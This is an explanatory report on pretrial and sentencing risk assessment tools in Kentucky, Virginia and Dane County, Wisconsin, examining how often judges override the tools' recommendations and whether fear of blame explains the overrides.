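# Fear of blame and judges' overrides of pretrial risk assessment tools

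## How a risk score reaches a judge deciding on release

In the United States, after police book an arrested person into jail, a judge decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. No court has yet convicted the defendant of the charges. The judge can order release on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision, require money first, or refuse release. In many courts, the judge also has a score from a pretrial risk assessment tool. This statistical tool, usually a points checklist, estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again while the case is pending. Both events are called pretrial misconduct. State or local policy often ties the score to a recommendation, such as release without money bail.

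Judges can reject the tool's recommendation, and in several places they often do. A common explanation is that they fear blame. The public may blame a judge for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, but hardly ever for jailing one needlessly. Whether this explanation holds depends partly on how scoring and bail work, because those procedures determine what counts as rejecting a recommendation and what then happens to the defendant.

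Judges are legally meant to set the lowest bail that will secure appearance in court and public safety, according to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Gouldin (2020), in *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making*, describes the same principle for every kind of release condition. Federal and state statutes make release on recognizance (a bare promise to return) the default, and where the government identifies a real risk, the judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that address it. But Gouldin notes that release on recognizance has fallen over several decades while detention has risen, and that money bail is still the condition judges use most.

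### From booking to the judge's decision

Kentucky is a useful example because a single agency, Pretrial Services, covers all 120 counties. Suppose police arrest a man there on a misdemeanour charge in 2012. After booking, a pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviews him and fills in a checklist called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. Most of the answers come from his criminal record and the current charge, but a few depend on his circumstances, which can be hard to prove. For example, the officer counts him as having a settled local address only if at least five people, reached through his own phone, confirm that he has lived in the area for the past year.

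In Kentucky, the officer phones a judge within 24 hours of booking. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the case, because Kentucky police have full authority to bring charges. Albright listened to eight sample calls that were on the agency's website in 2019. In them, the judge heard the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges, and an account of the incident quoted from the police report. The judge decides in a few minutes. Kentucky has used phone calls since 1976 because parts of the state are thinly populated. In-person hearings are common elsewhere, and judges there may also weigh the lawyers' arguments, as Fresno County, California, describes in *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*.

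The table lists the twelve questions and their points as they stood from March 2011 to June 2013. The last column shows the points for an invented defendant who moved to town four months ago, works full time, has earlier misdemeanour convictions and once missed a court date in one of those cases.

| Question | Points if it counts against the defendant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past twelve months | 2 | 2 |
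| No verified means of support | 1 | 0 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 | 0 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier missed date for a criminal traffic violation | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier felony convictions | 1 | 0 |
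| Earlier violent crime convictions | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **6** |

The officer converts the total into a level of low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), and the judge hears only the level over the phone. The man in the example scores 6, which is "moderate". If he had lived in town for a year and could prove it, he would have scored 4 and been "low". With a second case pending, he would have scored 13, and the judge would still have heard "moderate". The levels only rank groups by risk, so a judge who hears "moderate" learns that the defendant belongs to a riskier group than "low", but not how likely misconduct is in either group.

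Pretrial Services fitted a regression to Kentucky's own court data and converted the result into whole-number weights, without using machine learning. The scoring changed on March 18, 2011. Before then, a pending case added 5 points instead of 7, and the high risk level began at 13 points. The change moved a defendant whose only risk factor was a pending case from low to moderate risk.

From June 2011, a state law, HB 463, required judges to consider the risk level during the call and recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but Albright reports that a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

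*Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026), written from inside the agency, describes the current process, which involves more staff and more documents than before. One specialist enters the police citation and interviews the defendant, and since 2017 a separate one has scored the risk. Staff search the state's court records, the warrant system and the national crime database. If a case goes to a judge, the judge now receives the citation, the risk scores with the recommendation, the local court history and any out-of-state record. Many cases no longer reach a judge, because under a protocol that became mandatory in January 2017, Pretrial Services releases certain low and moderate risk defendants charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours. Judges therefore no longer make many of the easiest decisions, so override rates from 2012 and 2026 would cover quite different sets of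 defendants.

### The Public Safety Assessment

In July 2013, Kentucky replaced its own checklist with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed from a dataset of about 750,000 observations. The PSA uses nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge is pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Unlike the old checklist, it does not include questions about jobs and addresses.

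The PSA also reports different risks separately. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), explains that four of the factors are used to score the risk of missing court and seven to score the risk of any new arrest, each on a scale from 1 to 6. Five factors determine whether the report includes a "violence flag", a yes-or-no warning about a new violent arrest. A judge can therefore see that a defendant is likely to miss court but unlikely to be arrested again, which Kentucky's single risk level could not show.

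The tool is widely used and still spreading. In mid-2026, APPR's *Implementing the PSA* listed Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, and 148 counties and cities in 24 other states. Three of those counties, in California, North Carolina and South Dakota, are listed as starting in 2026. Thirty of the 148 are in New Mexico, where Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg carried out a statewide validation for the court administration (*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, 2025). The APPR list records adoptions but doesn't show which places later stopped using the tool, so the number of courts using it today could be somewhat lower.

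### Why a prediction is not a recommendation

A score ranks defendants by risk, but someone still has to decide how many of them to release.

Kentucky's legislature set the cut-off at 14 points, so the recommendation to release without money bail covered about 90% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have roughly matched how often judges were already granting such release, and a cut-off of 2 would have recommended it less often. The twelve questions, the points and the predictions would have been the same at all three cut-offs, so the choice of 14 reflected the legislature's view that judges were demanding money too often.

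Kentucky's supreme court made a similar choice when it set up automatic release. *Kentucky Supreme Court Expands Availability of Pretrial Release*, a summary by the law firm Adams Attorneys, describes a combined PSA score from 2 to 12, with 2 to 5 as low, 6 to 9 as moderate and 10 or more as high. Automatic release stops at 7, in the middle of the moderate band. Two people facing the same minor charge can both be rated moderate, but the one with a 7 can leave without a judge's involvement while the one with an 8 waits for the phone call to a judge.

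The PSA procedure separates the scores from the recommendation. Each jurisdiction must write its own Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions, before it starts using the tool. Two counties can therefore give a defendant the same scores but recommend different conditions.

The label "high risk" can obscure how much judgement goes into choosing the cut point above which a tool applies it. In *Dangerous Defendants*, the law professor Mayson collected the probabilities behind the label in several tools of the early 2010s. In the top bracket of the federal tool, the projected chance of a new arrest before trial was 10%. In Florida's, it was 16% over six months. Defendants with the PSA's violence flag had about an 8% chance of being arrested for a violent offence within six months. At Florida's rate, about 84 of every hundred "high risk" defendants would go six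 months without a new arrest. Whether a 16% chance justifies jailing all hundred depends on how one weighs liberty against safety, which more data would not resolve.

Kentucky's statute leaves the final decision to the judge, even though it provides that the court "shall" release a low risk defendant on recognizance or on an unsecured bond, which is a sum the defendant owes only if he breaks the terms (FindLaw's text, current to January 2025). The same rule covers moderate risk defendants, except that the court must also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing. The court itself determines whether a defendant poses low or moderate risk, and the assessment is one of several things it considers. A judge who thinks the assessed level is wrong can therefore find the risk higher and require money bail. Other states have given the recommendation more weight in favor of detention.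 Mayson reports that New Jersey's 2017 regime allowed courts to detain a defendant on the recommendation alone.

### Money bail and detention

When a Kentucky judge denies non-financial release, the usual alternative is money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail, so the denial is often not a decision to jail the defendant. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *First Bond Amount Set by County* separates financial bonds from non-financial ones and puts cases in which the judge offered no release under a third heading.

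Whether a defendant is released after a judge sets a financial bond depends on the defendant's money and the form of bond the judge chose. Justia's *Section 431.520*, a 2013 text of Kentucky's bail law, includes a full cash deposit, a 10% deposit, and a bond backed by a guarantor the court accepts. Bail of $1,000 can therefore require a deposit of $1,000 or $100. In most states, a defendant who is short of cash can pay a commercial bail agent to post the bond, but Kentucky bans that business.

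Several rules help defendants who cannot afford bail. Under another provision in FindLaw's collection, the court must consider the defendant's means when it sets the amount. If he has not paid within 24 hours, the pretrial officer tells the court, and the judge can change the terms. He also earns a $100 credit towards bail for each day in jail, so ten days would cover bail of $1,000. A defendant whom the court finds to be a flight risk or a danger to others cannot earn this credit. A judge's reason for rejecting the recommendation may therefore also cost the defendant the credit, if it becomes a formal finding.

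The number of times judges demand money bail is a poor measure of how many people they keep in jail, because many defendants pay and many cannot. Mayson cites Philadelphia data from 2006 to 2013 in which 40% of defendants with bail of $500 or less stayed in jail. She also points out that nearly everyone in pretrial detention nationally has a bail amount set and could leave by posting it. Counting money bail as detention will overstate detention by a margin that varies from place to place, depending on the bail amounts and how poor the defendants are.

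### Overrides and errors

An override is a judge's decision that departs from the recommendation. A harsher override is more restrictive than the recommendation, such as setting $1,000 bail for a low risk defendant when the recommendation is non-financial release. A lenient override is less restrictive, such as granting release on recognizance when the recommendation under the local matrix is supervision.

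Whether judges can override a recommendation in a harsher or more lenient direction depends on what the policy recommends. Kentucky's HB 463 recommended release without money bail for low and moderate risk defendants and made no recommendation for high risk defendants. A judge who released a high risk defendant without money bail was therefore not overriding a recommendation, and the only possible override on money bail was to require it from a low or moderate risk defendant. Kentucky's figures therefore cannot show whether judges lean towards harshness when they can override in either direction. Testing that requires data from places whose recommendations include restrictive options.

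An override is also different from a mistake, which depends on what the defendant does or would have done. A judge makes a release error by releasing someone who then misses court or is arrested again, and a detention error by detaining someone who would have come back to court without a new offence. Judges can make either error while following the recommendation exactly. Only release errors can be identified in individual cases, because a man in jail cannot prove that he would have returned. This is part of the reason judges face such different consequences for the two errors.

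Money bail complicates both definitions. If a defendant posts $500 bail and commits a burglary the next week, the case counts as a release error, even though the judge refused to release him without bail. It counts as a detention error if he would have attended every hearing but stays in jail because he cannot raise the $500, even though the judge never ordered him held.

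## Kentucky: how judges responded to a recommendation to release

Before June 2011, Kentucky law attached no recommendation to a defendant's risk level, so a judge who required $500 bail from a low risk defendant was not overriding anything. HB 463 added a recommendation in every county on the same day, while the same judges continued to make bail decisions by phone. Kentucky therefore offers an unusually direct view of how judges respond when the law starts recommending leniency.

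### What the law required and what it left open

Kentucky's jail and prison population had grown for a decade and was straining the state budget by 2010, and the legislature wanted more people out of jail, according to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) for the American Constitution Society, a legal organisation. Judges had had access to some form of risk assessment since the 1970s but used it inconsistently.

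A judge has a duty to release a defendant only if the court itself finds the risk to be low or moderate. The rule as enacted, in the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), does not mention the assessment, although Stevenson and Doleac describe the reform as making the assessment mandatory. The version current in 2025, which FindLaw reproduces, expressly directs the court to consider it. A related section, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Release on personal recognizance or unsecured bail bond*, also allows a court to refuse such release if it finds, "in the exercise of its discretion", that the person is a flight risk or a danger to others.

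Albright found that a few words to the pretrial officer were enough for an override. The release rule requires a written order only when the judge denies a defendant the $100 daily credit towards bail. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense* also requires judges to document their reasons for refusing release on certain drug charges that would normally end in probation. A 2015 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly would have required a written finding, with reasons specific to the defendant, whenever a judge found someone risky, but the 2025 text contains no such requirement. According to The Intercept, nobody oversees how Kentucky judges use the scores, and judges face no penalty for ignoring them.

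### The first months under the new rule

The main study of what happened after the law took effect is Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which covers about 1.03 million criminal cases from 2009 to 2016. Because the law took effect everywhere in Kentucky at once, she had no unaffected counties in the state to use for comparison. Instead, she checked whether rates such as the share of defendants who get non-financial release jumped away from their earlier trends when the law began in June 2011. Slow changes in crime or the economy would not produce a sudden jump.

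However, HB 463 made other changes in the same month that could also have affected releases. The $100 daily credit began on the same day as the release rule, so some defendants may have got out because of the credit rather than because a judge followed the recommendation. Counting only releases within three days of booking limits this problem, because defendants can earn at most a few hundred dollars in credit in that time.

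The table gives Stevenson's results by risk level.

| Risk level | Non-financial release before HB 463 | Non-financial release after | Change | Change in release within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 57% | +22 points | +9 points |
| Moderate | 15% | 31% | +16 points | +7 points |
| High | 5% | 7% | +2 points | −4 points |

Judges clearly responded to the recommendation, but they still refused non-financial release to 43% of low risk defendants and 69% of moderate risk defendants. After June 2011, each of those refusals overrode the recommendation in the harsher direction.

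High-risk defendants became slightly less likely to be released within three days, even though HB 463 made no recommendation about them. Judges may have taken the word "high" as a warning and set bail that fewer people could pay.

The scoring change of March 2011, which moved some defendants with a pending case from low to moderate risk, makes these comparisons less exact. If judges had always released those defendants less often than others rated low, but more often than others rated moderate, moving them would raise the release rate in both groups without any judge deciding a case differently. Figures for all defendants avoid this problem and show a smaller change. The Intercept, reporting on Stevenson's study, puts the rise in non-financial release at 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect.

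### Why so few more people got out

The share of all defendants who were free before trial rose by much less, from 63% to 67%. (Stevenson and Doleac's brief gives these percentages for low and moderate risk defendants only, but Stevenson's article, the fuller account, gives them for all defendants.) If judges had always followed the recommendation, at least 90% of defendants would have been released, a gain of at least 27 points instead of four.

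Overrides explain much of the shortfall. The rest comes from defendants who benefited from the new rule but would have left jail anyway. Out of every hundred defendants, about 13 more got non-financial release, but only about four more got out of jail before trial. So roughly nine of the 13 would previously have paid their bail and gone home. The reform saved them money and perhaps a night or two in jail. The nine is a net figure, since any high-risk defendants who lost their release would offset some of the gains among other defendants.

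The payment required for release can be small. In a case described in The Advocate-Messenger's *Study says Kentucky's 50th Circuit Court has been discriminating against poor defendants*, a public defender asked for release without money, and the judge instead reduced the bail to a $5,000 bond with 5% payable. The defendant paid $250 and a $25 filing fee and left jail the next day. Granting the request would have added one non-financial release without changing the number of people released.

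The same kind of decision does serious harm to other defendants. The Intercept describes a 29-year-old man in Hardin County, arrested for third-degree burglary, whom the tool rated as moderate risk. The judge set bail at $15,000. The man worked at a Subway restaurant and could not raise the money. He spent six months in jail, then pleaded guilty and received five years of probation. Under HB 463, a moderate rating carried a recommendation of release without money, so the judge overrode the recommendation by setting cash bail, although the article presents the bail as a consequence of the rating. The bail credit of $100 for each day in jail would have covered the full $15,000 in about five months, so he probably did not receive it, perhaps because officials considered him a flight risk.

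A judge can avoid blame for a release by setting bail at $15,000 if the defendant is too poor to pay it. Bail of $250 hardly reduces the chance of a release error, because the defendant is home the next day. A judge might still set it to give the defendant a reason to return to court, or to be able to say later that he had demanded something. A large share of the overrides seem to have involved low bail like this, and Kentucky's release figures don't show which motive judges had.

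### How the change wore off

The response to HB 463 did not last. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. She found that more than half of the gain in non-financial release had disappeared by January 2016. By 2015, the overall release rate was lower than it had been before HB 463.

Kentucky switched to the PSA in July 2013, in the middle of this decline, but the new tool is unlikely to have caused it. The Intercept reports that the tool had no effect on how many people the state released.

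A return to old habits can't be the whole explanation either, because the release rate would then have drifted back towards 63% and stopped there. It fell below that, even though non-financial release was still somewhat more common than before the reform, so fewer people must have been getting out by paying. Judges may have set higher bail when they still required money, or the defendants who had to pay may have been poorer. The mix of cases may also have changed. If police book fewer people for trivial offences, the release rate falls even if judges' standards stay the same. A decline that began before 2011 and continued after the reform would look similar.

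The timing fits fear of blame reasonably well. A judge might follow the new recommendation at first, see some released defendants get into trouble, and conclude that the recommendation offers little protection from blame. The timing fits judges returning to old habits just as well, since judges pay most attention to a rule when it is new. A statewide trend can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show whether individual judges became stricter after one of their own releases went wrong.

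### Missed court dates and new arrests

Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased after HB 463. Some increase was almost unavoidable once more defendants were released, because people in jail cannot miss court dates or commit crimes in the community.

*Disparate Justice*, a report by the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a research group that favours bail reform, gives a court appearance rate of 79% for released defendants in 2018, and 63% for those with the highest risk of missing court. It found that 89% of released defendants faced no new charge before trial, compared with 76% of those the tool rated as more likely to reoffend. If the four extra people released per hundred in 2011 had behaved like the average released defendant of 2018, about one of the four would have missed court. Roughly one in nine of the extra people released would have faced a new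 charge, which is one additional case for every 225 or so defendants booked. These are rough estimates, and the true rates were probably better because most of the newly released were low or moderate risk.

Missed court dates could also have risen because the nine or so defendants per hundred who no longer had to pay no longer stood to lose a deposit by staying away. If money bail makes people more likely to return, removing it would raise missed dates even among people who would have been free anyway. The evidence on this is disputed. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy cites a study by the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform organisation, which found that unsecured bonds worked as well as money bail for court appearance and public safety.

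The increase means that judges had some reason to worry about release errors, because following the recommendation more often led to more of them. It also prevented some detention errors, but judges never hear about those.

### Differences between judges and between counties

Kentucky judges varied widely in how often they followed the recommendation, which statewide averages don't show. Stevenson and Doleac calculated the share of low and moderate risk defendants to whom each judge granted non-financial release. The median judge granted it to 37%, and so overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, while others almost never did.

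Counties vary about as much. In 2018, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, the share of cases that ended in non-financial release ranged from 5% in McCracken County to 68% in Martin County. These figures include high risk defendants, so part of the variation could come from differences in who gets arrested. But rates also differed widely between neighbouring counties. Marshall County, which borders McCracken, had a rate of 51%. Henderson County had a rate of 11%, while neighbouring Daviess County had a rate of 52%. The risk of the people arrested is unlikely to change that sharply between adjacent counties.

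The effect of requiring money bail also varied by county. In Hopkins County, 99% of cases with money bail ended in release, so refusing non-financial release there kept almost nobody in jail. In Wolfe County, only 17% of such cases ended in release. The court data do not include bail amounts, but the Center suggests it is plausible that Hopkins judges set amounts people could afford. The Center also cites a separate state analysis of 2016 data, which found no correlation between bail amounts and defendants' risk levels across Kentucky. If judges were using bail mainly to hold the people most likely to offend, one would expect higher amounts for higher-risk defendants.

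The variation among judges complicates the idea that blame drives overrides. Kentucky's circuit judges, who handle felonies, are elected to eight-year terms in nonpartisan races, so all of them answer to voters. That shared pressure could make judges harsher across the state, but it can't alone explain why one judge nearly always follows the recommendation and another nearly never does. Blame could explain that gap only if the pressure differed from place to place, perhaps because some counties have harsher voters, a more attentive local paper or a recent notorious case. Otherwise the gap must have another cause, such as the judges' own views about bail or the custom of the local courthouse. Judges also overrode moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to a 2019 study that The Intercept cites.

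In the 2018 cases that judges still decided themselves, they released defendants without requiring money in 40%, demanded money in 57% and offered no release in the remaining 3%. Of the 124,102 cases with money bail, 48,866 (39%) led to release. That adds about 22 points to the 40%, for a total of roughly 62%. The total before HB 463 was similar, at 63%, but the two don't cover the same people. The 2018 count leaves out defendants whom Pretrial Services released automatically, without a judge, and cases that had no bond hearing. Many of the easiest cases are therefore missing, and the share of all arrested people who were released was higher than 62%.

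### Attempts to change the rule

The Intercept describes a bill that would have changed HB 463's release rule by requiring detention for people with high risk scores and dropping the obligation to release those with low scores. The bill never got out of committee.

The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2025), a bill drafted for the 2026 session, would move away from the 2011 presumption. Similar bills came before the General Assembly in 2024 and 2025, but the presumption was still in force when drafters completed the latest version in December 2025.

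The 2026 bill targets the steps where judges had kept their discretion. Pretrial Services, instead of the court, would determine the risk level with a validated tool, so a judge could no longer avoid the presumption simply by rating the risk higher than the tool's result. A pretrial officer would order release, without a judge, for many low and moderate risk defendants facing a misdemeanour or a Class D felony, the lowest grade of felony.

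The bill would make money bail rare by limiting it to high risk defendants who might miss court but pose no danger to the public and do not face a violent or sexual charge. A judge could impose it only after a hearing at which the defendant had a lawyer. The bill expressly forbids using money bail to protect the community or to prevent someone's release. To keep a low or moderate risk defendant in jail until trial, the judge would have to hold a hearing within five days, find clear and convincing evidence that no set of non-financial conditions would work, and give the findings and reasons in writing. This process would replace overrides made in a few words over the phone.

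Some parts of the bill are stricter than current law. A moderate risk defendant charged with a violent or sexual offence would have to stay in jail until that hearing, whereas under the present rule the court is to release moderate risk defendants whatever the charge. The bill would also abolish the $100 daily credit.

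## Virginia and other places: how often and in which direction judges depart

In their 2018 brief, Stevenson and Doleac cite Virginia, along with Kentucky, as a state where judges often refused lenient recommendations. The Virginia evidence, however, concerns sentencing, not pretrial release. The judges were choosing between prison, jail and a punishment in the community for people already convicted. Sentencing judges have reasons to be harsh that bail judges lack. A judge may think a thief deserves prison even if the thief is unlikely to reoffend, so a judge who refuses a lenient recommendation at sentencing is not necessarily acting out of fear of a new crime.

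### Virginia's sentencing tool

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the legislature asked for a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission piloted one in the late 1990s and launched a revised version statewide in July 2002.

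*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) gives the fullest account of the tool. The tool applies only to people convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud offence who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines already recommend jail or prison. It uses points to estimate the chance of a new felony conviction within three years. In the 2002 version, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier terms in custody added only nine.

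A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheet and, if the score is below the cut-off, ticks the box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover page. Diversion means probation or a shorter term in a local jail for someone facing prison, and probation or another sentence served in the community for someone facing jail.

Virginia judges must give a written reason when they sentence outside the guidelines, but they don't have to explain ignoring the ticked box. The box only adds diversion to the sentences that count as within the guidelines, so a judge who sends a low-risk defendant to prison for the usual term is still complying.

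In Stevenson and Doleac's brief, the diversion rate among eligible offenders was 34% before statewide adoption of the tool and 33% after. The share who went to prison or jail rose from 81% to 82%. Diversion and incarceration add up to more than 100% because a jail term in place of prison counts as both. The median judge diverted about 40% of the defendants whom the tool recommended for diversion. The strictest judges diverted around 20% and the most lenient almost 70%.

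Their later work supports this. The 2019 paper compares eligible and ineligible defendants before and after adoption, which removes any trend that affected both groups, and finds no net change in incarceration. Judges followed the recommendation in 44% of the cases where the tool made one, close to the median judge's 40%. The journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), also finds no detectable fall in incarceration. One check in the *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) estimates an increase of 0.5 to 1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

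A separate count from more than a decade later gives almost the same rate. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2018) reports that 3,396 of 8,443 eligible offenders (40.2%) scored as low risk. Judges followed the recommendation to give an alternative sentence in 1,433 of these cases (42.2%) and rejected it in the other 1,963. The published version dates the cases to 2016. Most of the alternative sentences were still incarceration, in a local jail instead of state prison.

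### Judges moved in both directions

Judges responded to the tool even though the diversion rate stayed flat. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were alike in age, record and recommended sentence, and differed mainly in whether the cover page had a tick. Defendants with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

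Overall incarceration could stay level only if judges became harsher towards defendants whose box was not ticked, and they seem to have done so. After adoption, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The tool recommended nothing for higher scorers beyond the guideline sentence they already faced, but judges apparently read the empty box as a warning, much as some Kentucky judges may have read the word "high".

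This complicates the claim that judges accept harsh advice and reject lenient advice. If Virginia's judges had done only that, incarceration would have gone up. Instead, they used the score to change which defendants went to prison, and the total stayed about the same. But the score predicted reoffending only weakly. According to the appendix, a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

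The appendix also simulates what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation. Incarceration would have fallen by about 19 percentage points if every low-risk defendant had avoided custody, and by about 7 points if those facing prison had served a year in jail instead. Another version keeps the year in jail but gives every higher-scoring defendant the average sentence for their score, which removes the leniency judges had shown some of them. Incarceration then rises by about 5 points. Judges diverted 16% of the defendants whom the tool had not recommended for diversion, and a count of refused recommendations leaves them out.

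### Who makes the decision in Virginia

Some of the refusals were not entirely the judge's decision. Juries set the sentence in about 2% of Virginia's felony convictions, and judges decide about another 10% after trials without a jury. The rest are guilty pleas, in which the prosecutor may have agreed a specific sentence with the defence. The judge must approve the deal, so both sides consider what the judge will accept, but the prosecutor has a large influence on whether a low risk defendant is diverted. Court staff also failed to complete the risk worksheet in some eligible cases, and the Commission told Stevenson and Doleac that this was more common when the plea agreement had fixed the sentence.

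Judges can also divert people only to programmes that exist. Research cited in the 2019 paper suggests that they divert more low risk defendants where the county offers alternatives such as mental health treatment. A lack of programmes can't account for all the refusals to divert, because diversion was low even in many of Virginia's most populous counties. County diversion rates ranged from 15% to 72%, with no consistent regional pattern and no strong link to population density.

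The judges disagree about the tool. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half said they always or almost always considered its results, and 38% said they relied primarily on their own experience. One judge reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and told Garrett and Monahan, "I also don't go to psychics." They also found that judges had received almost no training on the subject and that some didn't fully realise the assessment was available.

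### Virginia before trial

Virginia also rates defendants' risk before trial. For certain charges, state law required judges to presume against bail, so defendants stayed in jail unless that presumption was overcome. *Impacts of Presumptions Against Bail on Pretrial Release and Public Safety* (2023) reports that defendants who faced a presumption were released less often, but the difference wasn't concentrated among those at higher risk of a new offence. Judges detained many defendants with the lowest risk ratings at higher rates when a presumption applied.

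Among defendants released despite a presumption against it, fewer than 5% were charged with a new violent offence before trial, nearly the same share as among released defendants who had faced no presumption. Judges chose whom to release, so the similar rates don't prove that those who stayed in jail would have behaved as well.

These figures compare legal defaults, not recommendations tied to a score, so they aren't override rates. They do show judges following a statute that favored detention despite a low risk rating.

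### Counts from other courts

The table compares how often judges departed from recommendations in several places. The last column shows which kinds of departure each figure covers.

| Place and decision | What was recommended | How often judges departed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, bail, median judge | Release without money bail for low and moderate risk | About two-thirds | Harsher only |
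| Virginia, sentencing tool, 2016 | Diversion for low risk | 58% | Harsher only |
| Virginia, felony guidelines in general | A range of sentences | About 20% | Both, evenly split |
| Harris County, Texas, bail | Release | Up to 66% | Harsher only |
| Cook County, Illinois, bail | Bail decisions based on a risk tool | 85% | Not separated |

The Harris County figure comes from a federal lawsuit over the county's cash bail system. Citing the appeals court's ruling, Garrett and Monahan report that judges departed from pretrial services' recommendations to release as much as 66% of the time. The figure covers only those recommendations, so every departure was necessarily harsher than what pretrial services recommended.

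Garrett and Monahan cite a 2016 Chicago Sun-Times report on a review of more than 1,500 cases in Cook County, which includes Chicago. Judges made bail decisions contrary to a new risk tool 85% of the time. That rate doesn't show how often judges were harsher than the tool, because releasing someone on easier terms than it suggested also counts as a contrary decision. The rate also depends on how many options the tool has. If a tool can recommend six levels of supervision and bail, a judge who chooses the neighbouring level has departed from it, but the same decision would count as agreement under a tool that offers only release or detention.

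Virginia's ordinary felony guidelines recommend a sentencing range for each case, and judges can go above or below it. Stevenson and Doleac report that about 80% of sentences have fallen within the range since fiscal year 2000, while roughly 10% were harsher and 10% more lenient. The same judges refused most diversion recommendations, and the legislature could decline to reappoint them for either kind of decision. If the ranges sit near the middle of what judges would have done anyway, one would expect an even split between harsher and more lenient departures.

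New Jersey is the usual counterexample to Kentucky. Its jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the governor appoints New Jersey's judges, and that two successive governors championed reform. But the risk assessment was only one part of a comprehensive law, so the smaller jail population shows the effect of the reform as a whole. Judges could still have overridden many individual recommendations. Because the system could recommend detention as well as release, its case records could in principle show overrides in both directions.

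### The Dane County trial

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran the strongest test of how a pretrial tool changes decisions, a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, they describe it as the first such trial of a modern risk score's effect on judges.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered new cases in sequence. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see which number was coming, so they couldn't steer a case into either group. In even-numbered cases, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

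In both groups, the judge also had a police officer's sworn statement describing the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes spoke about the defendant's home, job and family, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the defendant's record.

Unlike Kentucky's law, the Dane County policy made a recommendation for every defendant. It recommended a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return, for defendants who scored 4 or less on both six-point scales and had no violence flag. It recommended a large cash bail for those with a violence flag or a 6 on either scale, and a small cash bail for everyone else. The judge could therefore be harsher than the recommendation in some cases and more lenient in others.

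The 2020 analysis covers 1,891 people arrested in the first twelve months, and counts only each person's first case.

| Judge's decision | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Cash bail under $1,000 | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Cash bail of $1,000 or more | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |

The PSA printout made almost no difference overall, though opposite changes may have cancelled out, as they did in Virginia. Without the PSA, 79% of women and 74% of men got a signature bond, compared with 84% of women and 72% of men with it. Imai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Only about a fifth of the defendants were women, so a difference of a few points among them could easily be chance.

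Imai and colleagues also evaluated the PSA's recommendations by looking for the decisions that would best balance the harm from a missed court date or new crime against the harm from being needlessly strict with someone who would have caused no trouble. They found that the recommendations may be too severe, unless one treats the harm from misconduct as much greater than the harm from an unnecessary restriction. A judge who greatly feared blame for a release would weigh the harms that way and would find the recommendations about right.

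If the recommendations were too severe, a judge who corrected them would be making lenient overrides, the reverse of the usual account of Kentucky. The trial may therefore be an exception to the pattern of judges being harsher than the tools. But it covers only one county, and judges there were already giving signature bonds to three-quarters of defendants before they saw any score, whereas Kentucky's judges had started out far stricter.

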